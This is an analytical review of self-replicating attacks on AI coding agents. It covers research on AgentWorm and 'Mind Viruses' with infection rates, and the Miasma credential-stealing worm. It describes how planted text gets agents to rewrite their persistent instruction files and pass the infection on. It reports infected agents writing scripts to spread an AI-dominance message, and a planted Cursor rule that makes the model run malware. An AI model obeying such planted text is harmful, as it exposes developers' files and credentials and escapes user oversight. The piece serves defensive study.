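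CopyPasta doesn't need flaws like the four AgentHopper used, because the user has already asked the agent to write files. But Yeung gives no success rate, and the demonstration ends after one copy. The attack also changes many files at once, so a developer who reviews the agent's work could easily notice it. Yeung thinks Morris II fell short in practice because people usually check emails before sending them. CopyPasta has the same weakness wherever developers check their agents' changes.

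*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports measured infection rates for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services. OpenClaw loads a file of standing instructions every time it starts. In each trial, an infected agent tried to get another agent to add the attack to this file. The trial counted as a success only if the second agent did so, carried out the attacker's command after a restart, and later passed the infection on in an ordinary chat.

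Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. It also depended on how the attack arrived. The rate was 82% for a "skill", which is an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, 55% for a direct message and 51% for a web page. The infected agent could make three attempts of up to eight turns each. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after all three. Text in a source file can't reply to an agent's objections, but an agent may read it again whenever a developer asks about the file.

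The overall rate is close to the 70% assumed for this step in the worked example above, but the match only weakly supports that assumption because the trials used different software and a quiet test network. Zhang and colleagues expect lower rates in real use, where other messages compete for the agent's attention and people may notice odd requests. They also forecast that the infection could level off at about 95% of 40,000 agents, even with the most resistant model. That forecast deserves little weight because it uses the test rates unchanged and assumes that every agent meets five others per cycle.

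Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied text that persuades an agent to adopt an idea or a task and pass it on. They had another model rewrite each text over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. In their first experiment, six coding agents shared a software project. One was infected from the start and could only send messages.

A text promoting the dominance of AI over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The Haiku agents did adopt a harmless text about protecting whales. Some infected Gemini agents wrote small programs to help the text about AI dominance spread. One of these programs inserted it at the top of the files in a folder, much as AgentHopper's program did. Infection was much rarer when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then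 had to infect the rest.

The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Four of the texts asked for a specific action, ranging from creating a file with a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting the user's files. One of these secretly changed git to mark every file the user committed. All four spread with both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the infection rate stayed fairly constant from hop to hop.

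Agents that saved the text in their persistent prompt file, which they loaded at every start, infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. Agents that saved it in some other file did so in 17%, mostly because they overlooked or ignored it when they next started. AgentHopper largely avoids this problem because an agent has to act on its text only once.

Newer or stronger models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop a harmless text specifically for it.

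### What happens when a model makes the copies

A model that passes on a text in its own words changes it. In one of the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, a message about the rights of AI systems became a general appeal for agents to take one another seriously, with no mention of rights. The message kept spreading just as well, but one that changes this way would be little use to an attacker who needs every victim to run a particular command.

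Telling the model to copy the text word for word helps, and the action texts' infection rates probably held up because they did this. But when Zhang and colleagues had infected agents check each new copy word by word, the direct messages still weakened along the way, with an order from a "coordinator" becoming a suggestion from a peer. Each hop by direct message succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 96% for skills, which travel as files. If every hop had the same chance, about 82% of skill chains would survive five hops, but only 22% of direct-message chains would. The chain tests seem to have used only Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so chains would probably break sooner with the others.

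AgentHopper's copies don't degrade, because a program makes them. Papadopoulos and colleagues arrived at a similar design when they tried to infect agents on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their texts failed, partly because agents diluted them when reposting. The only version with moderate success got the agent to run a script that overwrote the agent's persistent prompt file with an infected one. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-spreading text but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

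### Warnings and sandboxes

A one-paragraph warning to agents about self-spreading ideas cut infections to almost nothing in the chain experiment. The warning still worked after Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop texts that could overcome it. Some of the warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the text.

Zhang and colleagues found written rules much less effective. The strictest set they tested, which told agents not to change their own instruction files at a stranger's request, reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. The two studies used different models and attacks, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible cause is that the rules and the planted text ended up in the same trusted file, where the model often followed whichever gave more specific steps.

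A warning about self-spreading text might also do little against AgentHopper. Its text contained instructions to change a setting and run a program, and the agent could follow them without detecting that the program would make copies.

Controls outside the model worked better. Blocking commands stopped AgentWorm's payloads from running, but the infection kept spreading because agents edit files through a separate tool. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the infection completely because changes to the instruction file disappeared when the session ended. Zhang and colleagues looked at 50 configurations that users had published on GitHub, as backups or from active deployments, and none had the sandbox turned on. A coding agent can't discard everything it writes, because the user wants to keep the code, so its sandbox would have to protect the configuration files specifically.

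### How Miasma worked

Miasma was a real worm that stole developers' credentials. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, it was a new version of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm whose code the criminal group TeamPCP had released in May 2026. Security companies first reported Miasma on 1 June, after finding it in Red Hat packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code.

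Two days later it was also spreading through GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes the cycle:

1. The worm uses a stolen GitHub token, a credential that lets software act for a user, to add its program and several small configuration files to every repository the token can reach.
2. A developer downloads one of these repositories and opens it in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code.
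3. The tool starts the program, which searches the machine for credentials to GitHub, npm and cloud services.
4. The program uploads what it finds to public repositories that the attackers created. If it has found another GitHub token, the cycle starts again.

One maintainer had five repositories infected within 49 seconds.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI can run a command when a session starts, and VS Code can run a task when someone opens a folder. Miasma used these features as designed. For Cursor, it planted a rule telling the model that it had to run the program to set up the project. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, calls this rule a prompt injection. In some repositories the worm also replaced the project's test command, so the program could start on a build server without a coding agent.

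SafeDep says opening an infected project was enough. This may be slightly too strong for VS Code, which normally asks whether the user trusts a new folder before running tasks from it. Many developers would probably say yes to a project they already knew.

### How far Miasma spread

On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. The evidence doesn't support treating all of them as infected with the Miasma worm, as several reports do, including *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenSourceMalware thinks GitHub chose the repositories based on who owned them, and at the time called the connection to Miasma circumstantial.

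The connection is now firm for at least two repositories. SafeDep found the worm's files in Azure/durabletask and in a collection of sample code for fine-tuning language models. Kurmi dates the durabletask commit to 5 June, a few hours before the shutdown, while SafeDep's date of 3 June refers to the start of the wider attack. The commit carried a false date in 2020. The attackers used the same contributor's account they had used in May to publish malicious versions of the durabletask package.

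Microsoft first told The Hacker News (2026) that it had removed repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and had restored some of them. By 9 June it said it had restored them all, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). The shutdown broke Azure deployments at other companies whose build systems download a tool from one of the disabled repositories each time they deploy.

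Outside Microsoft, SafeDep gives the number 123 twice, for different things. Its first search found 123 repositories with the worm's configuration files, and it published the list on 5 June. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports what had happened to them by 11 June:

| State on 11 June | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still infected | 86 | 70% |
| Cleaned | 21 | 17% |
| Disabled, deleted or private | 16 | 13% |

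A new search found more infected repositories. Together with the 86, the total was again 123, in 56 accounts. Both searches probably missed many others, because GitHub's code search covers only a repository's default branch, and Miasma also infected other branches.

Those side branches made the worm hard to remove. Several teams cleaned the main branch but left the worm on others. A branch protection rule that covered only the main branch would also have left the others unprotected. The worm forged the maintainer's name on nearly all of the commits that SafeDep catalogued and backdated them, so Git's record of who changed what is less useful for tracing an infection than it seems.

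These are counts of repositories, not of developers who ran the program. For example, one stolen token was enough to infect the five repositories hit in 49 seconds. SafeDep thinks the token was probably stolen earlier, when the repositories' maintainer installed a poisoned npm package. He had replaced his tokens and rebuilt his laptops in May, but the old token still worked because he had not revoked the authorization behind it.

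SafeDep traces no infection to a developer who opened a poisoned repository in a coding agent. That route clearly existed, but poisoned packages may have supplied most of the stolen tokens. Miasma's attackers returned to poisoning packages later that month. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) describes a 24 June attack that used a hijacked npm account to update more than 20 package versions in under three seconds.

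### Miasma and AgentHopper compared

| | AgentHopper | Miasma |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Demonstration | Stealing credentials |
| Tools | Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q, Kiro | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code |
| What it plants | Text at the top of source files | Configuration files and a program |
| What the developer does | Asks an agent about an infected file | Opens the project |
| What starts the program | A model that obeys the text | Usually an automatic start-up feature |
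| Where the program comes from | A separate server | The infected repository |
| How it gets into other repositories | Forced push from the developer's machine | Push with a stolen token |
| What would stop it | Patches for the four flaws | Limits on start-up features and revoked credentials |

Both attacks target several tools and use an ordinary program to make the copies. Unlike AgentHopper, Miasma does not need a download server, because each infected repository contains the worm itself. AgentHopper also had to push from the machine it had infected, whereas a stolen token works from anywhere, so the attackers could keep infecting a developer's repositories after the developer had switched off or cleaned the machine.

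SafeDep compares the Miasma worm to s1ngularity, an attack on the Nx build system in August 2025, the same month as Rehberger's series. The s1ngularity malware used the Claude, Amazon Q and Gemini agents already on victims' machines to look for secrets, and it compromised 2,180 GitHub accounts. SafeDep gives no indication that Miasma's makers took the idea from AgentHopper.

### Whether attackers need prompt injection

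Miasma confirms much of Rehberger's warning. Ten months after he described how malware could spread through a developer's other projects, criminals were pushing files aimed at coding agents into every repository they could reach. One of those files listed tasks for VS Code to run, a kind of file he had warned Microsoft about.

But Miasma seldom relied on prompt injection, which takes an attacker extra work. The attacker has to find wording that each model will follow, and may have to start again when a vendor releases a new model. A start-up command runs every time, however the model would have responded to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues call self-spreading text a "real but currently limited" threat. They argue that an attacker who controls one agent in a coding team usually controls the whole machine already, and so has little reason to infect the other agents.

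So far, the evidence suggests that attackers have easier routes than the one Rehberger demonstrated. Malware did spread where he predicted, but criminals started it by simpler means.

Prompt injection still has the advantage of not requiring credentials. Miasma needed a stolen token before it could put anything in a repository, but an attacker using prompt injection only has to plant text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a public project. The attacker could get in this way and use ordinary malware for the rest of the attack. Prompt injection would also become more attractive if coding tools began asking before running commands from newly downloaded projects.
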